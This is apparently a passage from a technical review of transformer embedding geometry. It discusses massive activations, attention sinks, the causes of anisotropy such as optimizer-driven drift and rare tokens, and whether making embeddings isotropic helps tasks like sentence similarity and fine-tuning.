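A massive activation is an extremely large value in a fixed dimension that occurs at only a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark. The common definition, from 2024, requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median of the token's vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of 24 recent models meet this definition, although the printed values for two of them, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 27B, give ratios of only about 60 and 740. The largest recorded value was about 700,000, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The Qwen 3.5 models, including one of the same size, stayed below 1,000, so parameter count is a poor guide to how large a model's largest activations become.

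Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how Llama 2 produces them. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's normalized vector $h$ by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and maps the product back to the original size. For spike tokens, SiLU hardly changes its input, so the output is a product of two linear functions of $h$. In the dimensions that spike, the output is approximately

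$$\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k \, d \cos^2\theta ,$$

where $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant for dimension $k$. (The paper's last step has $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead, which omits the square.) A vector in a random direction gives $\lambda_k$ on average, while one that points exactly along $s$ gives 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B. All the spiking dimensions have nearly the same $s$, which is why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

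Almost any token lines up with $s$ when it comes first in a text. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position. A first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text and turn it towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar result. The spike stays in the residual stream through the middle layers until one or more late blocks add values of the opposite sign. This may be why first tokens in GPT-2 point in almost the same direction from layer 2 to layer 11 but not in the last layer.

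In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a sudden jump of this kind in layer 7 of Qwen 3 4B. They attribute part of it to the normalization just before the feed-forward block, whose learned scale favours the first token. This is compatible with the account by Sun and colleagues, who fold that scale into the matrices that follow. Chen and colleagues report that in Gemma and Qwen 3.5 the largest values instead build up gradually with depth.

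### Why attention heads use the spike

In most current models, normalization comes before each block and rescales the vector to a length of $\sqrt{d}$. If a vector with 4,096 dimensions has two values of 1,000 and 500 and the rest are around 1, normalization turns the large values into about 57 and 29 and shrinks the others to about 0.06, which removes nearly everything specific to the token. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.997, even if their small coordinates are unrelated. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector from every spike token in every text.

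Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default target. Each head takes a weighted average of the available tokens' vectors. The weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so many heads put most of the weight on a token with little content, called an attention sink. Heads can find the sink easily if its vector is always the same.

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks can occur without spikes by training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

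| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Tanh function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization removed most of the spike but left the sinks, so sinks do not require massive activations. The gate, which lets the model reduce an attention head's output directly depending on the current token, nearly eliminated both sinks and spikes without raising perplexity. This suggests that sinks are mainly a way for a head to contribute little when its output would not be useful. Sinks also became much rarer when the model was trained only on predictions with a long context, which fits the view of Sun and colleagues that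 sinks help heads ignore distant tokens.

A model that has learned to use spikes still depends on them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which only some layers use full attention and the others use a version that needs less computation. The spikes peak just before each full-attention layer, and when the researchers moved that layer and retrained the model, the spike moved with it. Deleting the four largest coordinates before every full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 21.9 to 63.6 per cent of its normal level. Weakening spikes slightly may be harmless or even useful. Shi and colleagues raised Qwen 3 4B's MMLU score from 53.8 to 54.3 by masking some of the dimensions entering attention.

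### How spikes grow during training

Chance largely determines which dimension develops the spike. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts and found no overlap between each version's three largest dimensions. In the version they followed over time, the dimensions that ended up largest were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

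Large values also affect learning. Every later token that attends to the sink contributes to its gradient, the signal used to update the model during training. Normalization divides this gradient by the overall size of the sink's vector, so a large vector shields the sink from conflicting corrections. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time from a model with 51 million parameters, and the gradient grew roughly as this rule predicts. Removing the largest coordinate changed the vector's overall size by only about 5 per cent, so the shielding came from many large coordinates together. In bigger models with a few isolated spikes, a single coordinate may matter more.

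Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, limits the growth. The spike's peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay rate, so four times as much decay roughly halves the peak. In Sun and colleagues' larger models, turning off weight decay likewise raised the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275.

### Different effects on average cosine

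Outlier dimensions that are large for most tokens raise the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at BERT's outlier dimensions in up to 95 per cent of tokens. If a dimension made up half the squared length of 95 per cent of the vectors, always with the same sign, and was zero in the rest, it would add $(0.95 \times \sqrt{0.5})^2$, or 0.45, to the average cosine.

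A massive activation at the first of 128 tokens adds at most $(1/128)^2$, or 0.00006, to the average cosine similarity, because two randomly drawn tokens are rarely both first. Such activations can make first tokens nearly identical and push IsoScore close to zero, but they cannot produce a cone that includes most tokens. Experiments that zero a whole dimension for every token, as Roh and colleagues did, cannot show whether the model relied on these activations or on values that are large across most tokens.

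However, subtracting the mean embedding to remove a cone can create one when a few tokens have spikes. Suppose one token in 128 has a value of 3,000 in a dimension where all the others have 0. The mean in that dimension is 23.4, so centering moves every ordinary token from 0 to −23.4. If the other 767 dimensions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average cosine between ordinary tokens rises from 0 to about 0.42. Leaving the spike tokens out when computing the mean avoids this.

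## Why embeddings become anisotropic: explanations from 2019 to 2026

Massive activations occur at too few tokens to make most of a layer's vectors point the same way, so the narrow cone must have another cause. Researchers have investigated the training loss, the optimizer, self-attention and the unequal frequencies of words. The best-supported explanation, which combines the loss with the Adam optimizer, applies to the table of token vectors at the bottom of the model. For the layers above, where a few rogue dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity, the evidence is mostly correlational, and the large Pythia models are a counterexample to the strongest claims.

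### The push on a token that never occurs

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Jun Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate from English to German and found that nearly all pairs of its word vectors had a positive cosine similarity. They describe word2vec's vectors, by contrast, as spread around the origin. Skip-gram vectors also have a large common mean, however, so the difference is one of degree.

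Their explanation starts from the way a model predicts words. At each position the last layer produces a vector $h$, the hidden state. The model takes its inner product with an output vector $w_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)} .$$

Now take a token that is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training text. Let $w$ be its output vector and $h_1, \dots, h_M$ the hidden states at all training positions, and let $C_m$ be the sum of $\exp(w_j \cdot h_m)$ over all the other tokens. With everything else fixed, the part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

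$$L(w) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \log\big(\exp(w \cdot h_m) + C_m\big),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m p_m h_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp(w \cdot h_m)}{\exp(w \cdot h_m) + C_m} .$$

Training moves $w$ against the gradient. Because every $p_m$ is positive, every hidden state pushes $w$ away from itself. Two tokens that never occur receive nearly the same pushes, so their embeddings move in nearly the same direction.

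### When the drift has no limit

Whether the drift ever stops depends on the hidden states. Suppose some direction $v$ has a negative inner product with all of them. Moving $w$ along $v$ lowers every term of the loss towards $\log C_m$ without ever reaching it, so $w$ has no finite optimum. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin. (If the origin lies on the boundary of the hull, $w$ can still drift without limit in some cases, so the condition is sufficient for unbounded drift but not strictly necessary.)

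LayerNorm makes the condition very likely to hold. Before the learned scale and shift, the coordinates of a normalized vector add up to zero. A hidden state with coordinates $h_i = g_i z_i + b_i$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i},$$

and the right-hand side is the same for every token. Unless it happens to be exactly zero, all the hidden states lie on a flat surface that misses the origin, and so does their convex hull. This argument needs the mean subtraction. Llama and many other current models use a simpler normalization that only rescales the vector, and for them the condition depends on the hidden states themselves.

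Even where the optimum is infinitely far away, plain gradient descent moves toward it slowly. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $p_m$, which shrinks exponentially as $w \cdot h_m$ becomes more negative, so the distance $w$ moves grows only logarithmically with training time.

Real vocabularies consist mostly of tokens that are rare but do occur. Gao and colleagues treat the loss for a rare word as a mixture of $f$, the loss on sentences without the word, and $g$, the loss on the small proportion $\epsilon$ of sentences with it. If $f$ is strongly convex with constant $\alpha$, the size of $g$ stays below $B$ and its curvature above $-\beta$, then the optimum $x_\epsilon$ of the mixture lies close to the optimum $x$ of $f$ alone:

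$$\|x - x_\epsilon\|^2 \leq \frac{4\epsilon B}{\alpha - \epsilon(\alpha + \beta)} , \qquad \epsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} .$$

Two rare words are absent from almost the same sentences, so their optima should be close together. However, the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which always has a finite minimum, and the loss for an absent word has no finite minimum when the drift is unbounded. The theorem therefore applies only if training also penalizes long vectors, and a weak penalty makes $\alpha$ small, which restricts the result to extremely rare words. The theorem supports the idea that rare words cluster, but it does not extend the proof about unbounded drift.

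### From the output table to the input

Adding the same vector $a$ to every output vector $w_i$ does not change the predictions, because it adds $a \cdot h$ to every score and softmax is unaffected by a constant added to all scores. The loss therefore neither favors nor penalizes such an offset.

Many models use the same table for input and output (weight tying), so the drifted output vectors also enter the first layer, and residual connections carry their common offset to later layers. In a model with separate tables, the drift would stay in the output table.

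Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, traced most of the anisotropy in word embedding tables to a shift of all the vectors in one direction. They called the mechanism the common enemy effect, because at each position the correct token moves towards the hidden state and all the others move away from it. Subtracting the mean vector made the tables almost perfectly isotropic. This shows that the shift was the main cause of the high cosine similarities, but it is weak evidence of isotropy in the strict sense.

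### Why the optimizer matters

The common enemy effect cannot move the mean by itself, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. The gradient on the output vector of token $i$, when the correct token is $t$, is

$$\nabla_{w_i} = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\, h ,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. One token moves towards $h$ and thousands move away, but the thousands together move exactly as far as the one. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps proportional to the gradient, the mean output vector therefore stays where it started. This is an important difference from skip-gram, where several false pairs push against a single pull.

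Language models almost always train with Adam instead. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.85$). If one token is ten thousand times rarer than another, Adam enlarges its steps about a hundredfold relative to the other's, so the steps no longer cancel.

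Adam moves the mean embedding away from the hidden states, as a small example shows. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 common ones make up 90 per cent of the text and 900 rare ones the other 10 per cent. An untrained model gives each token a probability of 0.1 per cent, which is too low for the common tokens and too high for the rare ones. In units of the average hidden state, the expected steps under SGD total +0.8 for the common tokens and −0.8 for the rare ones, so they cancel. Each common token is 81 times as frequent as each rare one, so Adam makes the rare tokens' steps nine times larger relative to those of the common tokens. The totals become +0.8 and −7.2, and the mean moves away from the hidden states. Any other uneven distribution of frequencies would move it in the same direction.

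Adam also keeps the embeddings of tokens that never occur from slowing down as they drift. Their gradients shrink, but Adam divides by the size of those gradients, so the steps stay about the same size until the gradients become negligible.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the explanation by training pairs of models that differed only in the optimizer for the token table. Their Coupled Adam uses the same divisor for every token, the average over the vocabulary, so the steps cancel again. The table shows the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length, and Mu and Viswanath's partition score, which is 1 for perfect isotropy.

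| Model size | Training tokens | Optimizer for the table | Relative length of mean | Partition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | SGD | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | Adam | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 |
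| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 |

This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, because changing one part of the optimizer removed nearly all of the offset in the small models and most of it in the large ones. The relative length of the mean vector is a better measure here than the partition score. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the embedding table's learning rate under Coupled Adam, the vectors grew to over 20 units long and the partition score fell to 0.01, although the mean was only 6 per cent as long as the average vector.

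Some offset remains under Coupled Adam, and it increases with the size of the model and its training set. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes it, since a tied table also receives gradients from its use as input, and these need not cancel. They did not test this. Shravan's measurements of token tables are loosely consistent with this explanation. In SmolLM2-135M, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which use tied tables, the mean vector is an estimated 0.24 to 0.67 times as long as the typical vector. The estimates are 0.10 to 0.22 for GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, which have separate tables. But the three tied models are also by far the smallest, so model size could explain the difference just as well.

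The optimizer probably explains much of the cone in GPT-2's input layer. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.484 between randomly chosen embeddings there, which corresponds to a mean vector about 0.70 times as long as the typical embedding. The GPT-2-like models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam had ratios of 0.63 to 0.82. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from running text and the others count each token once. The mean vector in GPT-2's input layer is also spread over many dimensions, as expected from a drift along an arbitrary direction. The optimizer does not explain why one to three dimensions dominate the upper layers. In BERT, at least, those dimensions became large even after Kovaleva and colleagues had zeroed them in the input.

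### Anisotropy without rare words

If rare tokens were the only cause, models without a vocabulary of words or word pieces should be nearly free of anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5, which build their vectors from characters or bytes. In all four, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors was clearly raised in at least one layer. The averages were higher in the models that also predict characters or bytes than in those that predict words or word pieces, and they were extremely high in ByT5's decoder.

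This is less decisive than it seems, because small vocabularies have unused entries too. Of the 256 possible bytes, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and many others are rare in English. Godey and colleagues have a better argument, which is that the effect also appears in the middle of the network. A loss that pushes rare output vectors away would not obviously create an offset there, especially if the network does not also use those vectors as input.

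Godey and colleagues then tested speech and image models. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Results for image models were mixed. BEiT and DeiT had clearly anisotropic layers, but ViT had low averages throughout and MiT appeared isotropic, although both use self-attention. Most of the networks they classed as convolutional, which combine neighbouring pixels, were isotropic. ResNet-50 was the exception, and its vectors became more isotropic with depth. One of the isotropic networks, CvT, is a transformer with convolutions added, so it is another exception to the claim in the title.

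Godey and colleagues also asked whether a common drift explains the high cosines outside text. For each model, they correlated each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector, and found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT, Whisper-base, CANINE-c or MANTa. They conclude that anisotropy does not always come with drift. But a high average cosine always implies a common direction. The lack of correlation shows only that the raw length of the mean is a poor measure of how strongly the vectors share that direction, because the vectors' lengths also change from layer to layer.

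The test is also hard to interpret for images. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that drift could explain the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not that of image transformers. The 2024 version reports the reverse.

### Drift and sharp attention

Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention itself favours an offset. Each attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for every position, and softmax turns the inner products $q_i \cdot k_j$ into weights that determine how much position $i$ attends to each position $j$. Attention is sharp when most of the weight goes to a few positions.

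They began with a single untrained block, initialized like BERT's, and fed it 16 sequences of 512 random token vectors. They added the same random vector $b$ to every token vector and varied the length of $b$. The average cosine similarity was always slightly higher between output vectors than between input vectors. A short $b$ made little difference to attention, but as $b$ grew longer, the attention scores moved away from zero and attention became sharper. At one length of $b$, the input and output vectors had the same average length, which was of the same order as the lengths in a trained BERT. This suggests, but does not prove, that repeated blocks settle at such a point.

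Godey and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens in training, using saved checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different random starts. During training, the average query and the average key of most heads moved away from the origin along the same line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Attention became sharper at the same time, and other random starts gave similar results. Godey and colleagues argue that aligned drifts make the products of queries and keys larger, which makes sharp attention easier.

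The alignment cannot have this effect by itself. Write each key as the average key plus a remainder, $k_j = \bar k + e_j$, and each query as $q_i = \bar q + d_i$. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot e_j + d_i \cdot e_j .$$

The first term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. In a model like BERT, the average key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, however far it drifts and whatever it aligns with. Query drift can affect the weights through $\bar q \cdot e_j$, but this term adds the same amount to a key's score for every query. It can sharpen attention only by concentrating it on the same few tokens at every position.

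That describes an attention sink well, so the drift of queries may well help heads find one. It would not help a head whose target depends on the current word. The separator tokens and full stops that attract much of BERT's attention fit the description of a sink, so future experiments could test a narrower version of the explanation, limited to attention sinks.

Godey and colleagues state that they correlate factors and do not establish the causes of anisotropy, and that they have not proved that sharp attention requires it. They had no checkpoints for speech or image models, so their evidence from training comes entirely from one family of text models.

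### The Pythia counterexample

In the same year, Machina and Mercer reported that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. Pythia models are ordinary transformers with self-attention, trained to predict the next token. Machina and Mercer tracked them through training and found that the final LayerNorm of the large models changes in a way that makes the vectors isotropic. They also concluded that the anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories predicted.

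LayerNorm can do this through its shift and scale. If normalized coordinate $i$ averages $\bar z_i$ over all tokens, a shift of $b_i = -g_i \bar z_i$, where $g_i$ is the scale, makes the output average zero. A small $g_i$ can also shrink a rogue dimension. The final LayerNorm can therefore make much the same correction that researchers make when they standardize vectors afterwards.

Such a LayerNorm also removes the condition for unbounded drift. When the hidden states have a mean of zero, the origin lies inside their convex hull, so no direction has a negative inner product with all of them. Gao and colleagues' argument about LayerNorm holds for almost any fixed set of parameters, but training can bring the parameters arbitrarily close to the exception.

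Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's isotropy to its separate input and output embedding tables. This fits the rest of the evidence on tying, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because all the Pythia models have separate tables and only the large ones are unusually isotropic.

The results of the two 2024 papers are mostly compatible, although their titles contradict each other. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists Machina and Mercer's paper among studies of the last layer, and the final LayerNorm acts only there. Godey and colleagues averaged cosines at every layer and counted a model as anisotropic if any layer was. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that variance in decoders is most concentrated in the middle layers, so a model can have an isotropic output even if the vectors in its earlier layers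 are very uneven. The Pythia result refutes the claim that self-attention makes a transformer's final vectors anisotropic, but it does not settle whether self-attention tends to produce an offset in earlier layers.

The 36 outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer of Pythia-12B are also in some tension with this finding, since they add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words. Both findings can be true if the 36 dimensions account for only a small part of the vectors' squared length.

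### Word frequency and movement during training

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, looked for the cause in the course of training. They averaged each token's input embedding over many checkpoints after the initial phase and measured how far the token strayed from that average. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so more common tokens tended to stay closer to their average position.

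The correlation was only about −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and about 0.1 in the larger one. Bernas and colleagues call EuroBERT a weaker instance of the same pattern, because the smallest and largest distances still shift slightly in the expected direction. They suggest that EuroBERT differs because it learns by filling in masked tokens, with half of each text masked, and because its training data balances several languages. But the larger model's correlation has the opposite sign from the prediction, so it is better evidence against a general law than for a weak one.

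Even in the decoders, the correlation has more than one possible explanation. A value of −0.5 means that frequency accounts for a quarter of the variation in distance. Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens, which would produce the same pattern. The measure also doesn't distinguish a token that moves back and forth around a fixed point from one that moves steadily in one direction.

Bernas and colleagues add a geometric argument, which assumes that the vectors near a token's average position lie on a smooth curved surface. Over a short distance $t$, such a surface departs from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to $t^2$. If the curvature is 1 and $t$ is 0.1, the departure is about 0.005, a twentieth of the distance. The gradient on a layer's weights is the product of the error signal and the input vector, so weights applied to tangent directions receive much larger updates than weights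 applied to other directions. The layer then responds more to the tangent directions, which strengthens their influence on later updates.

Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In each layer, they used the strongest principal components of the activations from early in training as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient's squared size along these directions with its squared size along an equal number of others. Between early and late training, the ratio in the middle layer fell from 21 to 2.3 in the larger EuroBERT and from 59 to 22 in OLMo-1B, but rose from 66 to 337 in ModernCamemBERT. They conclude that the unevenness mostly arises early and then persists.

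Large ratios are to be expected even without their theory. The gradient they measured is

$$B = \sum_j \delta_j (x_j - \mu)^\top ,$$

where $x_j$ is an activation, $\mu$ the mean activation and $\delta_j$ the error signal. If the error signals were pure noise, unrelated to the activations, the expected squared size of $B$ along any direction would still be proportional to the activations' variance in that direction, which is largest along the strongest principal components. A fair baseline would be the ratio of the variances, and only a larger ratio would show that the errors favour these directions.

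The experiment therefore shows that gradients inherit the unevenness of the activations. This is compatible with a feedback loop but does not show how the unevenness began. Because the calculation subtracts the mean activation, it concerns isotropy in the strict sense and provides little evidence about the offset behind the narrow cone. Bernas and colleagues describe their analysis as local and valid mainly for early training.

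Training settings can also change how variance is spread across directions. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports that larger batches consistently raise effective rank, a measure of how many directions are in use, and that weaker weight decay lowers it substantially. A difference in effective rank between two models can therefore reflect their training settings as much as their architecture.

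### Why small models condense more

Much of the early evidence for extreme cones comes from the smallest GPT-2, which is a poor guide to larger models. In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between all tokens within each of 100 Wikipedia passages. In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all the cosines approached 1 in the deeper layers, and Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar but less extreme rise. They call this convergence *embedding condensation*. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the cosines stayed moderate or fell again after an initial rise.

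They also trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, varying only the width of the feed-forward blocks, because models in one family differ in more than size. The wider models condensed less, which is good evidence that capacity itself matters, at least early in training. This result also fits the finding that only the large Pythia models are isotropic.

Liu and colleagues' main score is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine, which shows whether cosines rise with depth but not how high they are. A model with cosines of 0.9 in every layer would score zero. They report that the average cosine over the last few layers shows the same trend with model size, though less clearly. Tokens from the same passage also share a context, so some of their similarity may come from that context rather than from a cone that includes all texts.

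Condensation is strongest before training starts. In checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the correlation with depth was strongly positive at initialization, then fell and finally became negative. A likely reason for the strong initial correlation is that an untrained attention head spreads its weight almost evenly, so it adds nearly the same average vector to every position, and each further layer repeats this. Geshkovski and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under idealized conditions, the vectors in a transformer cluster towards a single point as the number of layers grows.

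This complicates the link between anisotropy and sharp attention, because here cosines rise when attention is most even. Both effects can occur if even attention makes an untrained model's tokens similar and attention sinks later add a separate offset. The OLMo result does not prove that training reduces the cosines themselves, because the correlation with depth would also fall if cosines rose in the lower layers. Under Adam, the offset in the token table does grow with training.

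Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, does not prevent condensation in the small model. Liu and colleagues found much the same condensation in Qwen 2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as in ordinary Qwen 2.5 models of the same sizes. Distillation makes the small model's predictions resemble the large model's but does not directly constrain the angles between the small model's internal vectors.

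## Whether embeddings should be isotropic

Liu and colleagues treat condensation as a defect and design a training loss to counteract it. Other researchers have found that models do better when their embeddings become less isotropic. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test different tasks. A more even spread usually helps when researchers use cosine to compare vectors from a model never trained for similarity. It rarely helps a fine-tuned model, and can harm one whose strongest directions encode the answer. Language models seem to improve slightly when the cosines between their embeddings are lower, but low cosines amount to isotropy only in the loose sense.

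### Comparisons by angle

In their review of earlier work, Mickus and colleagues found that the reported benefits of isotropy come mostly from tasks that need graded judgements, such as ranking sentence pairs by similarity. They cite two studies from 2023 that go beyond similarity tests. Haemmerl and colleagues found that isotropic spaces do much better on cross-lingual tasks, and Jung and colleagues found benefits for dense retrieval, which searches for documents by comparing their vectors with the query's vector. Mickus and colleagues suggest that clusters interfere with such tasks because they make similarity change abruptly at the cluster boundaries.

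A component shared by all sentences in a language can distort cross-lingual search. Suppose each sentence vector is the sum of a language part with squared length 4 and a meaning part with squared length 1, and that different languages and different meanings are at right angles. A sentence and its exact translation then have a cosine of 0.2, but two unrelated sentences in the same language have a cosine of 0.8. A search through texts in both languages would rank the translation below every unrelated sentence in the original language. Subtracting each language's mean vector corrects the ranking. If all the candidates are in one language, the language part doesn't affect their order.

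Rajaee and Pilehvar built a correction on the same idea, without knowing in advance what the clusters represent. They grouped the token vectors with k-means, then subtracted the mean and removed the strongest principal components within each cluster. The table compares this with the ordinary global correction, all-but-the-top. The scores are averages over seven sets of sentence pairs, calculated from the published results.

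| Model | Uncorrected | Global correction | Correction within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the global correction, and clustering adds about two points. Many clusters consisted of punctuation marks or stopwords, and these clusters' strongest directions reflected sentence structure. Verbs separated by tense. In BERT, two uses of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were on average farther apart (14.87) than two uses with different meanings in the same tense (14.24). After the correction, these distances were 10.32 and 10.50, so the uses with the same meaning were closer. The removed directions therefore contained information about grammar, which interferes with a test of meaning but could be essential in a test of tense.

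The correction also helped a small neural network classify texts from frozen BERT vectors, raising its average score on six tasks from 61.2 to 63.2. Whitening, by contrast, lowered accuracy in nearly all of Forooghi and colleagues' classification tests. The results probably differ because the correction removes a few strong directions and leaves the others at their original size, while whitening also magnifies the weakest ones.

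### The same corrections after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a task can make its strongest directions useful. In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the STS Benchmark, training the cosine of two averaged sentence vectors to match human ratings. They applied the same corrections to the original and fine-tuned models, with 27 clusters and 12 removed directions. The scores are rank correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100.

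| Correction | BERT, original | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14 | 84.41 | 33.99 | 81.08 |
| Subtract the mean | 59.70 | 84.94 | 37.66 | 81.34 |
| Subtract each cluster's mean | 67.73 | 80.10 | 60.32 | 76.03 |
| Remove 12 directions overall | 69.20 | 82.14 | 65.99 | 79.71 |
| Remove 12 directions per cluster | 74.01 | 64.43 | 73.86 | 60.96 |

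Correction within clusters improves the original BERT about two thirds as much as fine-tuning does, but lowers the fine-tuned BERT's score by 20 points. The task is graded and uses cosine, so neither of those features is enough to make isotropy helpful. Fine-tuning changed the content of the strong directions and the clusters. Before fine-tuning they reflect word frequency, punctuation and sentence structure, and afterwards they probably reflect what the sentences are about. Subtracting the overall mean is the only correction that helped in all four cases, though it added less than a point after fine-tuning.

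Rajaee and Pilehvar also removed the 700 weakest of the 768 directions from the fine-tuned models. BERT's score fell only to 82.93 and RoBERTa's to 78.59, so the remaining 68 directions contain nearly everything needed for the task. For BERT, this loss was slight compared with the loss from removing the 12 strongest directions, as they report, but RoBERTa lost more from removing the 700 weak directions (2.5 points) than the 12 strong ones (1.4).

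Fine-tuning made these models somewhat more isotropic by the partition score, although they remained far from isotropic. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) reports the opposite for intent detection, the task of classifying what a user wants from a short request. Fine-tuning BERT on a small set of labelled requests lowered the partition score on every target dataset. In a pilot experiment, however, performance dropped as isotropy increased. The paper nonetheless proposes a method that encourages isotropy during supervised training.

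### Penalties during fine-tuning

A model might adapt better to an isotropic space if it learned the task and the geometry together. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tested this with three methods in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*. The first penalizes the average cosine between the output vectors. The second, spectrum control, pulls the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly falling curve. The third is a flow network like the one in BERT-flow.

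Of 100 comparisons with untreated models on GLUE, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, two showed statistically significant improvements, about as many as chance alone would produce. One was on WNLI, a very small inference set, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 54.46 to 57.28 per cent. Always giving the more common answer scores 56.34 per cent. With only three runs per setting, however, the experiment could easily have missed small gains.

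Spectrum control hurt performance the most. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, it made each of the three models give the same answer for every sentence. Because it also raised the partition score to nearly 1, Ding and colleagues conclude that more isotropy goes with worse performance. But they measured isotropy on the output matrix, which for a classifier has only one row per class. CoLA has two classes, and two vectors cannot fill 768 dimensions evenly, so a score near 1 more likely means that the vectors had shrunk almost to zero. That would also explain why the models stopped distinguishing the classes.

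Their translation experiments are a better test, because the output matrix there has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Spectrum control raised the partition score of a multilingual BART model from about 0.88 to 1.00, but BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to about 16.3 for German to English. The cosine penalty and the flow network hardly changed either isotropy or BLEU. These results are good evidence against using the methods but weaker evidence about isotropy, because only spectrum control increased it noticeably, and that method imposed a particular set of singular values.

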